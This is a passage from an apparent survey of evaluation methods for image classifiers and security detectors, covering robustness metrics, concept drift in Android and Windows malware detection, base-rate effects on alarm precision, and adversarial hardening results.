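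If the list of attacks includes a very strong one, every network's worst-case score falls close to zero, and the scores no longer distinguish between networks. An attack that strong may also change what the picture shows, in which case the network isn't wrong to change its answer. Worst-case scoring is therefore useful only if the evaluator keeps such attacks off the list.

### One metric for every kind of data

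*A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers* (Spratling, 2023) proposes a single metric for five types of image: clean, corrupted, attacked, from new classes, and unrecognisable (such as scrambled pixels). A classifier should refuse to label the last two types. Existing metrics can't be averaged over all five because some measure how often labels are correct and others measure how well the classifier separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

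The metric, detection accuracy rate, lets a classifier reject an image when its confidence is below a threshold. The classifier succeeds when it accepts an image and labels it correctly, or rejects an image it would have mislabelled. Spratling sets the threshold so that the classifier accepts 95% of the clean images it labels correctly, and uses the same threshold for all the data. For example, if a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 clean images correctly, it accepts 855 of those. If it also rejects 60 of the 100 it mislabels, it scores 91.5%.

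The final score is the average over the five types, not over all the data sets, so adding another data set of new classes doesn't give that type more weight. Spratling trained the same network design on CIFAR-10 in five ways. The last column, which isn't part of the proposal, shows the lowest of the five results.

| Training | Clean | Corrupted | Attacked | New classes | Unrecognisable | Average | Lowest |
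|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.2 | 80.9 | 3.6 | 74.6 | 62.6 | 63.0 | 3.6 |
| With added noise | 89.2 | 84.9 | 29.6 | 51.9 | 56.3 | 62.4 | 29.6 |
| Adversarial | 85.5 | 80.3 | 68.6 | 49.8 | 13.3 | 59.5 | 13.3 |
| PixMix | 92.9 | 85.4 | 5.6 | 88.0 | 99.7 | 74.3 | 5.6 |
| RegMixup | 93.3 | 82.2 | 14.8 | 69.4 | 90.0 | 69.9 | 14.8 |

PixMix, which blends training pictures with fractals and other patterns, has the best average by a wide margin and scores 5.6 on attacked images. Adversarial training comes last. The table also shows that the adversarially trained network confidently labels most scrambled or random images as real objects, a weakness that papers on attacks never report.

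The ranking depends on which types of test data are included. Without the unrecognisable images, adversarial training moves from last to first, with an average of 71.0 against 68.0 for PixMix. With all five types, it overtakes PixMix when attacked images get more than about 35% of the weight and the other four types share the rest equally. Ranking by lowest result instead of average puts training with noise first. Spratling calls the choice of test data arbitrary and recommends reading the separate results alongside the average. This is sound advice because a buyer who saw only the average could choose a classifier that fails on almost every attacked image.

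The results also depend on the threshold for accepting images. When Spratling raised the share of accepted images from 95% to 99%, the ordinary network's average fell from 63.0 to 48.1 and it dropped from third place to last, though PixMix and RegMixup kept the top two places.

The scores on attacked images are probably too high, because AutoAttack is designed only to change the label. The adversarially trained network labelled 48.8% of images correctly under the ℓ∞ attack and 59.4% under the ℓ2 attack, an average of 54.1%. Its score was higher, at 68.6, because the network also gets credit for rejecting images it would have mislabelled. An attacker who knew about the rejection threshold would look for wrong answers given with high confidence, so testing a classifier that can reject images requires an adaptive attack that does this.

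### New classes under attack

A vision-language model such as CLIP matches images with written descriptions, so a user can add a class by typing its name, and the model should label images of that class correctly instead of rejecting them. In *Learning What Not to Learn*, Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) tested whether robustness extends to such classes. They split the classes in each of 11 image datasets into two groups, trained on 16 images per class from one group, and attacked images from both groups with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 4/255.

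To keep computation small, most of the methods compared use adversarial prompt tuning, which leaves the large model unchanged and adjusts only a few numbers fed in with the descriptions. In one test of this technique, the loss on attacked pictures stayed stable for the trained classes but kept rising for new ones, so held-back pictures of the trained classes wouldn't have revealed the problem.

The averages over the 11 collections are below. TeCoA applied adversarial training to the whole model in advance, without the 16 pictures per class that the other three methods used for prompt tuning. ADAPT-M is a version of the method Chen and colleagues propose.

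| Method | Clean, trained classes | Robust, trained classes | Clean, new classes | Robust, new classes | Harmonic mean | Ordinary mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 44.5% | 14.6% | 42.2% | 16.1% | 22.7 | 29.4 |
| APT | 58.6% | 27.4% | 30.1% | 11.0% | 22.5 | 31.8 |
| FAP | 58.0% | 28.0% | 39.8% | 16.2% | 28.6 | 35.5 |
| ADAPT-M | 56.8% | 28.5% | 41.4% | 17.8% | 30.1 | 36.1 |

APT nearly doubled TeCoA's robust accuracy on the trained classes, but its robust accuracy on the new classes was a third lower than TeCoA's. ADAPT-M did best on both groups of classes, but its robust accuracy on the new ones was still below 18%. On satellite photographs, FAP did better than ADAPT-M, with a harmonic mean of 44.6 compared with 37.1.

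Chen and colleagues rank the methods by the harmonic mean of the four accuracies, which is four divided by the sum of their reciprocals. It combines accuracy, robustness and generalisation to new classes, and falls between an average and a worst-case score. It is close to zero if any of the four accuracies is, so an accurate network with no defence scores poorly. TeCoA ranks just above APT on this measure, while the ordinary mean puts APT more than two points ahead.

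The harmonic mean still weights the accuracies it combines, because the value of a small gain in any one of them is inversely proportional to the square of that accuracy. For APT, one more point of robust accuracy on new classes counts about 29 times as much as one more point of clean accuracy on trained classes. Some users would agree with that ratio, but it comes from APT's results, not from users' stated priorities.

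Another summary in the same paper is the harmonic mean of six numbers. Three of them are accuracy on new classes under PGD, a second gradient attack and AutoAttack. These three measure nearly the same thing, so robustness on new classes makes up half the terms, when the lowest of the three would have been enough.

### Who chooses the shifts

Evaluators can adjust for the difficulty of each shift before averaging. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018) divides a network's error under each corruption by the error of AlexNet, an early image network, so that a corruption that is hard for every network doesn't dominate the average. Because AlexNet is always the reference, old scores don't change when a better network appears, whereas a better specialist can change old competitiveness ratios.

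The same benchmark has a relative version, which subtracts each network's clean error from its corrupted error, then divides by the same difference for AlexNet. Suppose AlexNet's error is 45% on clean pictures and 75% on corrupted ones, while network X's rises from 10% to 30% and network Y's from 25% to 35%. Lower scores are better. X has the better ordinary score, 40% against 47%. Y has the better relative score, 33% against 67%, although it makes more mistakes on both kinds of picture.

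These results don't establish which shifts to test. OODRobustBench took its 15 corruptions from an earlier benchmark and its six attacks from earlier papers. Reusing them makes sense for a research benchmark, where everyone needs the same test, but a hospital would learn more from testing on images from a new scanner than on images with added fog.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, divide the input space into small cells, estimate how robust the classifier is in each, and weight each cell by how often its inputs will occur in use. Engineers call these frequencies an operational profile. The method gives an estimated probability of misclassification per input, with a confidence level, which a buyer can interpret without knowing anything about ε.

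Suppose 90% of a system's inputs are ordinary pictures with an error rate of 5%, 9% are blurred pictures with an error rate of 30%, and 1% are attacked pictures with an error rate of 60%. The expected error is then 4.5 + 2.7 + 0.6 = 7.8%. Halving the error rate on blurred pictures would lower the expected error by 1.35 percentage points, and halving it on attacked pictures would lower the expected error by 0.3.

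The numbers are hard to fill in. Zhao and colleagues demonstrated their tool only on simplified cases, and for photographs the number of cells is extremely large, as with the bounds of Xu and Mannor. A developer could use a few broad groups of inputs, as in the example, and estimate their frequencies from records of past use. That works for cameras and weather, but much less well for the share of attacked inputs, because attackers decide that share.

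## How are security detectors judged when data and attackers change over time?

People who write spam and malware keep changing what they send, partly to get past the detector. Detectors therefore face new data and deliberate evasion at the same time, which image benchmarks imitate by attacking images that differ from the training data. Security researchers have an advantage over the makers of those benchmarks because their files are dated, so they can train a detector on one year's files and test it on the next year's.

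### Random splits

Evaluators usually split labelled data at random. In ten-fold cross-validation, they divide the data into ten parts and test a detector on each part after training it on the other nine. With malware, this means a detector can be trained on programs newer than those it is tested on. Malicious programs come in families of close relatives, and a random split puts at least one member of nearly every family into the training data. In use, a detector encounters families that did not exist when it was trained. Security researchers call this change in the data concept drift.

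*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured the effect on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. It tested two published detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, and scored them by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are real) and recall (the share of malware detected). The percentages in the table are the share of malware in both the training and the test data.

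| Test | DREBIN, 10% | MaMaDroid, 10% | DREBIN, 90% | MaMaDroid, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

With a realistic share of malware, DREBIN lost over a third of its score and MaMaDroid more than half. The loss doesn't show in the columns for 90% malware. A detector that flags every app has an F1 of 0.95 on that data, so scores of 0.94 and 0.96 mean very little. MaMaDroid's developers had reported an F1 of up to 0.99 on data with 86% malware, whereas estimates of the malware share among Android apps in circulation range from 6% to 18.8%.

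Pendlebury and colleagues set three rules for a fair test:

1. Every training file must be older than every test file.
2. The benign and malicious files in each test period must come from the same dates. Otherwise the detector may learn to tell old apps from new ones, for example by the Android functions they call.
3. The share of malware in the test data must match the share in real use.

Biggio and colleagues' spam experiment followed the first rule. The rules also matter when choosing features with the $G + \lambda S$ criterion, because splitting the data randomly can inflate $G$.

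### Area under time

To reduce a detector's decline to one number, Pendlebury and colleagues compute the area under time (AUT). They split the test data into $N$ equal periods, usually months, and compute a score, such as F1, for each period separately. If $f_k$ is the score in period $k$, then

$$\mathrm{AUT} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}f_1 + f_2 + \dots + f_{N-1} + \tfrac{1}{2}f_N}{N-1}$$

The AUT is the area under straight lines that join the scores, so the first and last scores get half weight. Monthly scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 give an AUT of 0.6. This is the same calculation as the average area under a robustness-perturbation curve, with months in place of budgets. With both measures, the ranking of detectors can depend on where the range ends. Over 24 months, a neural network that uses DREBIN's features had an AUT of 0.64, against 0.58 for DREBIN and 0.32 for MaMaDroid. DREBIN was ahead for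 the first few months, so it would be the better choice for someone who retrains often. Ranking the detectors by the best scores in their original papers would have put MaMaDroid first.

Retraining changes the results a great deal, but it requires labelling new apps. Labelling the 1% of apps that DREBIN was least sure of each month, 709 in all, raised its AUT to 0.71. Labelling all 71,988 apps raised it to 0.82. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 files a day. At that rate, the smaller set would take about nine days and the full set 900. Two AUT scores are therefore comparable only if the detectors had the same labelling budget. Even regular retraining may not keep a detector's performance steady, according to the extended version of the paper, *TESSERACT* (2024).

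### Lucky years and easy files

A test can follow all three rules and still give misleading results. In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) trained Android detectors on one year's data and computed the AUT over the next year, for four pairs of years. Results for three of the five detectors are below.

| Detector | Tested on 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | Mean | Standard deviation |
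|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.06 |
| DeepDrebin | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| MalScan | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.16 |

A researcher who tested only on 2018 would have ranked the three in the opposite order from a ranking by their means. Chow and colleagues call this temporal luck. Their remedy is the average area under time (A-AUT), the mean and standard deviation of the AUT over successive training periods.

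The source of the files can matter more than their year. Chow and colleagues took benign apps from Google Play and malware from other app shops, and five detectors reached an F1 between 0.81 and 0.94. When they swapped the shops in the test data only, F1 fell to between 0.06 and 0.08, because the detectors had mostly learned which shop an app came from.

Labels can also make a test too easy. Researchers often call a file malware if enough of the antivirus products on VirusTotal, a file-scanning service, flag it. A high threshold leaves out malware that most products miss. On one data set, lowering the threshold from 15 products to two cut a detector's AUT from 0.84 to 0.77. Chow and colleagues found that 95% of the Android malware data sets they surveyed broke at least three of their recommendations, so most published scores in this field are probably too high.

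### When attacks are rare

Network attacks are often far rarer than one in ten. Cárdenas and Baras (2006), in *Evaluation of Classifiers*, a paper from the University of Maryland, explain why a detector with an impressive error rate can then be nearly useless. Let $p$ be the share of inputs that are malicious, $P_D$ the share of those that the detector flags, and $P_{FA}$ the share of benign inputs it flags by mistake. By Bayes' rule, the share of alarms that are real is

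$$\mathrm{PPV} = \frac{p\,P_D}{p\,P_D + (1-p)\,P_{FA}}$$

Positive predictive value (PPV) is another name for precision. Suppose one file in 1,000 is malicious, and the detector catches 95% of malicious files and falsely flags 1% of benign ones. The table shows the results for a million files, with and without an attacker who halves the detection rate.

| | No evasion | Evasion halves detection |
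|---|---|---|
| Malicious files detected | 950 | 475 |
| Malicious files missed | 50 | 525 |
| False alarms | 9,990 | 9,990 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 8.7% | 4.5% |

Even without evasion, about ten out of eleven alarms are false. Evasion increases the number of missed files more than tenfold but reduces the total number of alarms by only 4%, so the people who investigate alarms would hardly notice.

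Developers commonly draw a ROC curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the detector's threshold varies. Cárdenas and Baras point out that few people can judge whether a false-alarm rate of 0.1% is much better than 0.5%. Their alternative, the Bayesian ROC curve (B-ROC), replaces the false-alarm rate with 1 − PPV, the share of alarms that are false. This share depends on $p$, which is usually uncertain, so they draw separate curves for several values of $p$, from one in ten to one in ten million. For the detector in the example, 91% of alarms would be correct if $p$ were one in ten, and about one in 1,050 would be correct if $p$ were one in 100,000.

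An evaluator could draw a second set of B-ROC curves using the detection rate under attack. One chart would then show ordinary performance, evasion and rarity without the evaluator choosing a weight for any of them. Cárdenas and Baras didn't do this. Each of their tests against attackers produces a single value, and they list the use of performance curves in such tests as an open problem.

One of those tests assumes that the attacker controls how often attacks happen. For example, an intrusion detector flags 75% of attacks and 50% of normal events, and an operator decides whether to act on its alarms. An operator who always follows the detector is wrong half the time when there are no attacks, while one who always ignores it is wrong every time when all events are attacks. If the operator follows the detector with probability 4/5 and ignores it otherwise, the chance of an error is 40% whatever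 attack rate $p$ the attacker chooses.

This removes the need to guess the attack rate, but assumes the attacker can't change the detection rate. If evasion halved detection to 37.5%, the same operator's chance of error would rise with the attack rate, up to 70%. The guarantee also gives missed attacks and false alarms equal weight, which few security teams would accept.

### Files that fooled antivirus products

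In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on 2.6 million files from 52 weeks and tested it on 606,000 files from the next 12. It caught 94.48% of malware at a false-alarm rate of 1%, almost the same as the detector in the example. Half of the test files were malicious, so 99% of its alarms were real. If only one file in 1,000 were malicious, about 9% of its alarms would be real at the same rates.

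They also collected 6,315 malicious files that none of the roughly 70 antivirus products on VirusTotal had flagged at first. In a test with these files, the area under the detector's ROC curve was 0.9542, down from 0.9969 in the main test, which means that the detector scored a random benign file above a random malicious one about 15 times as often. The area under its precision-recall curve fell from 0.9971 to 0.5722, partly because malware made up 2% of this test and 50% of the main one.

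The detector handled new malware families better than it handled the evasive files. On 75 families missing from the training data, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.8992, although malware made up under 1% of the files. The evasive files weren't designed to fool this particular detector, and some date from the training period, so the result on them doesn't measure robustness to an adaptive attack or performance over time.

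### Hardening detectors that age

Pendlebury and colleagues describe a deliberate attack as "an artificially induced worst-case concept drift scenario", but they left attacks out of their tests. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) used 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024 to study both drift and attacks. Malware made up 10% of the apps, and they chose the apps' dates and sources by Chow and colleagues' rules.

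REPLICANT is an attack that learns by trial and error which changes get malware past a detector. Each change copies code from a benign app into the malicious one without affecting how the malicious app works. McFadden and colleagues used REPLICANT to harden seven kinds of detector by adversarial training. In each of 15 rounds, they trained a new attacker with full knowledge of the detector and added the evasive apps it produced to the training data. For comparison, they did the same with APG, an older attack that greedily picks the most helpful changes for each app.

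Their time-based score is A-AUT(F1). For each of two training periods, 2021 and 2022, they compute AUT(F1), the area under the F1 score over the later test months, and then average the two:

$$\text{A-AUT}(F_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathrm{AUT}_{2021}(F_1) + \mathrm{AUT}_{2022}(F_1)\big)$$

Chow and colleagues' version also includes the standard deviation between periods. The table shows averages over the seven detectors, with F1 as a percentage.

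| Detectors | F1, first month | A-AUT(F1), several years | Evasion by REPLICANT | Evasion by APG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not hardened | 80.4 | 26.7 | – | – |
| Hardened with APG | 77.3 | 27.8 | 62.4% | 35.6% |
| Hardened with REPLICANT | 74.8 | 29.5 | 9.9% | 16.3% |

On average, detectors hardened with REPLICANT also resisted APG, which was not used in their training, while those hardened with APG resisted neither attack well. One detector, HCC, was an exception, letting through 18.2% of malware altered by REPLICANT but 51.2% of malware altered by APG.

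Hardening with REPLICANT lowered F1 by 5.6 points in the first month but raised the multi-year score by 2.8. A test on the first month alone would show the familiar trade-off between accuracy and robustness, while a test over several years would show a small gain in both. The multi-year score rose for four detectors and fell for three. Both effects are small compared with the effect of time, as the unhardened detectors' scores fell from 80.4 in the first month to an average of 26.7.

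Like other attack success rates, the evasion rates can understate how much malware gets through, because McFadden and colleagues attacked only malware that every detector recognised in its original form. If a detector misses 60% of new malware without any attack and an attacker gets 10% of the rest past it, the detector catches only 36% of the total.

### Attackers with new tools

REPLICANT and APG drew on the same stock of benign code, so APG was a new attack method with familiar tools. McFadden and colleagues also hardened detectors using half of the stock, then gave the attackers more of it in steps. REPLICANT's evasion rate against the detectors it had hardened rose from 8.7% with the original half to 91.3% with the full stock. A defence against evasion can therefore go out of date even if the malware doesn't change. An evaluation that holds back an attack method but none of the attacker's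 tools will overestimate how long the protection lasts.

The last experiment combined hardening with monthly updates, for which analysts labelled 400 apps a month. The evasion rates are averages over time for REPLICANT attacks with full knowledge of the detector.

| Detectors | A-AUT(F1) | Evasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated or hardened | 26.7 | 99.9% |
| Updated monthly | 49.8 | 98.2% |
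| Hardened once | 29.5 | 0.1% |
| Hardened once, then updated monthly | 47.9 | 19.4% |
| Updated and hardened again monthly | 49.0 | 0.6% |

Updates mostly fix the decline over time and hardening mostly fixes evasion, so a score for one is a poor guide to the other. Ordinary updates also undo some of the earlier hardening. The evasion rates in this table are probably too low, because the attacker kept the strategy it had learned in the training period while the detectors changed. Detectors hardened once let through 0.1% of attacked malware here and 9.9% in the earlier test. Monthly hardening looks like the best of the five options, but it still needs to be tested against an attacker who also learns every month.

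Another drawback of monthly F1 scores is that they change with the share of malware. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) avoids this by testing a Windows malware detector month by month at three fixed false-alarm rates. The detector regularly realigns itself to newer files, and one of the attacks alters working programs.

### Machine-generated domain names

Hardening can also help on new data without a visible early loss. In *Towards Robust Domain Generation Algorithm Classification*, Drichel, Meyer and Meyer (2024) studied detectors that protect networks from botnets, which are groups of infected computers under an attacker's control. Each infected computer looks up a long series of machine-generated domain names until it finds one that the attacker has registered. The detectors try to recognise these names from their letters.

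No person reads these lookups, so no perturbation budget limits how much an attacker can change a name. Drichel and colleagues built 32 attacks with full knowledge of the detector, and 19 of them made an ordinary detector miss nearly every malicious name. They then trained the detector on all the attacks, and again with each group of attacks left out in turn. In one of five training runs, leaving out an attack called MaskDGA raised its miss rate from 77% to 92%. HotFlip, which swaps characters one at a time, succeeded 96% of the time even when the detector had trained on it.

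The hardened detector did much better than the ordinary one against two simple tricks it had not been trained on. When about half of the characters in each name were replaced with hyphens, the ordinary detector missed 99.9% of the names and the hardened one missed 40.0%. When names were lengthened to 48 characters with extra copies of the letter "i", the ordinary detector missed 96.0% and the hardened one missed 2.4%.

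Drichel and colleagues trained the detectors on lookups from a German university up to November 2017 and tested them on a company's network in April 2019. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the ordinary detector caught 69.0% of malicious names and the hardened one 73.3%. On 27 name generators that appeared after the training period, the average detection rates were 75.8% and 80.5%. They report no trade-off between robustness and performance. Because the test data were recorded 17 months after the training period, this result fits McFadden and colleagues' finding that hardening can reduce performance at first and improve it later.

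The rarity of malicious names is a problem here too. The company's network produced 373 million benign names in the month, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would mean 373,000 false alarms. The 46 generators active that month produced about 1.2 million names, an average of 26,000 each. If one generator of average size were present on the network, only about 5% of the hardened detector's alarms would be real.

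Drichel and colleagues reply that a real system would judge a computer by many lookups instead of one. If the system raised an alarm when the detector flagged at least five of ten names, and errors on different names were independent, the hardened detector would catch 97% of infected computers with almost no false alarms. In practice the errors would not be independent, because harmless software that looks up odd names would trigger several flags at once. Combining lookups also magnifies the effect of evasion. If an attack makes the detector miss half of the names, the system catches 62% of infected computers, and if the attack works as often as HotFlip, the system catches practically none.
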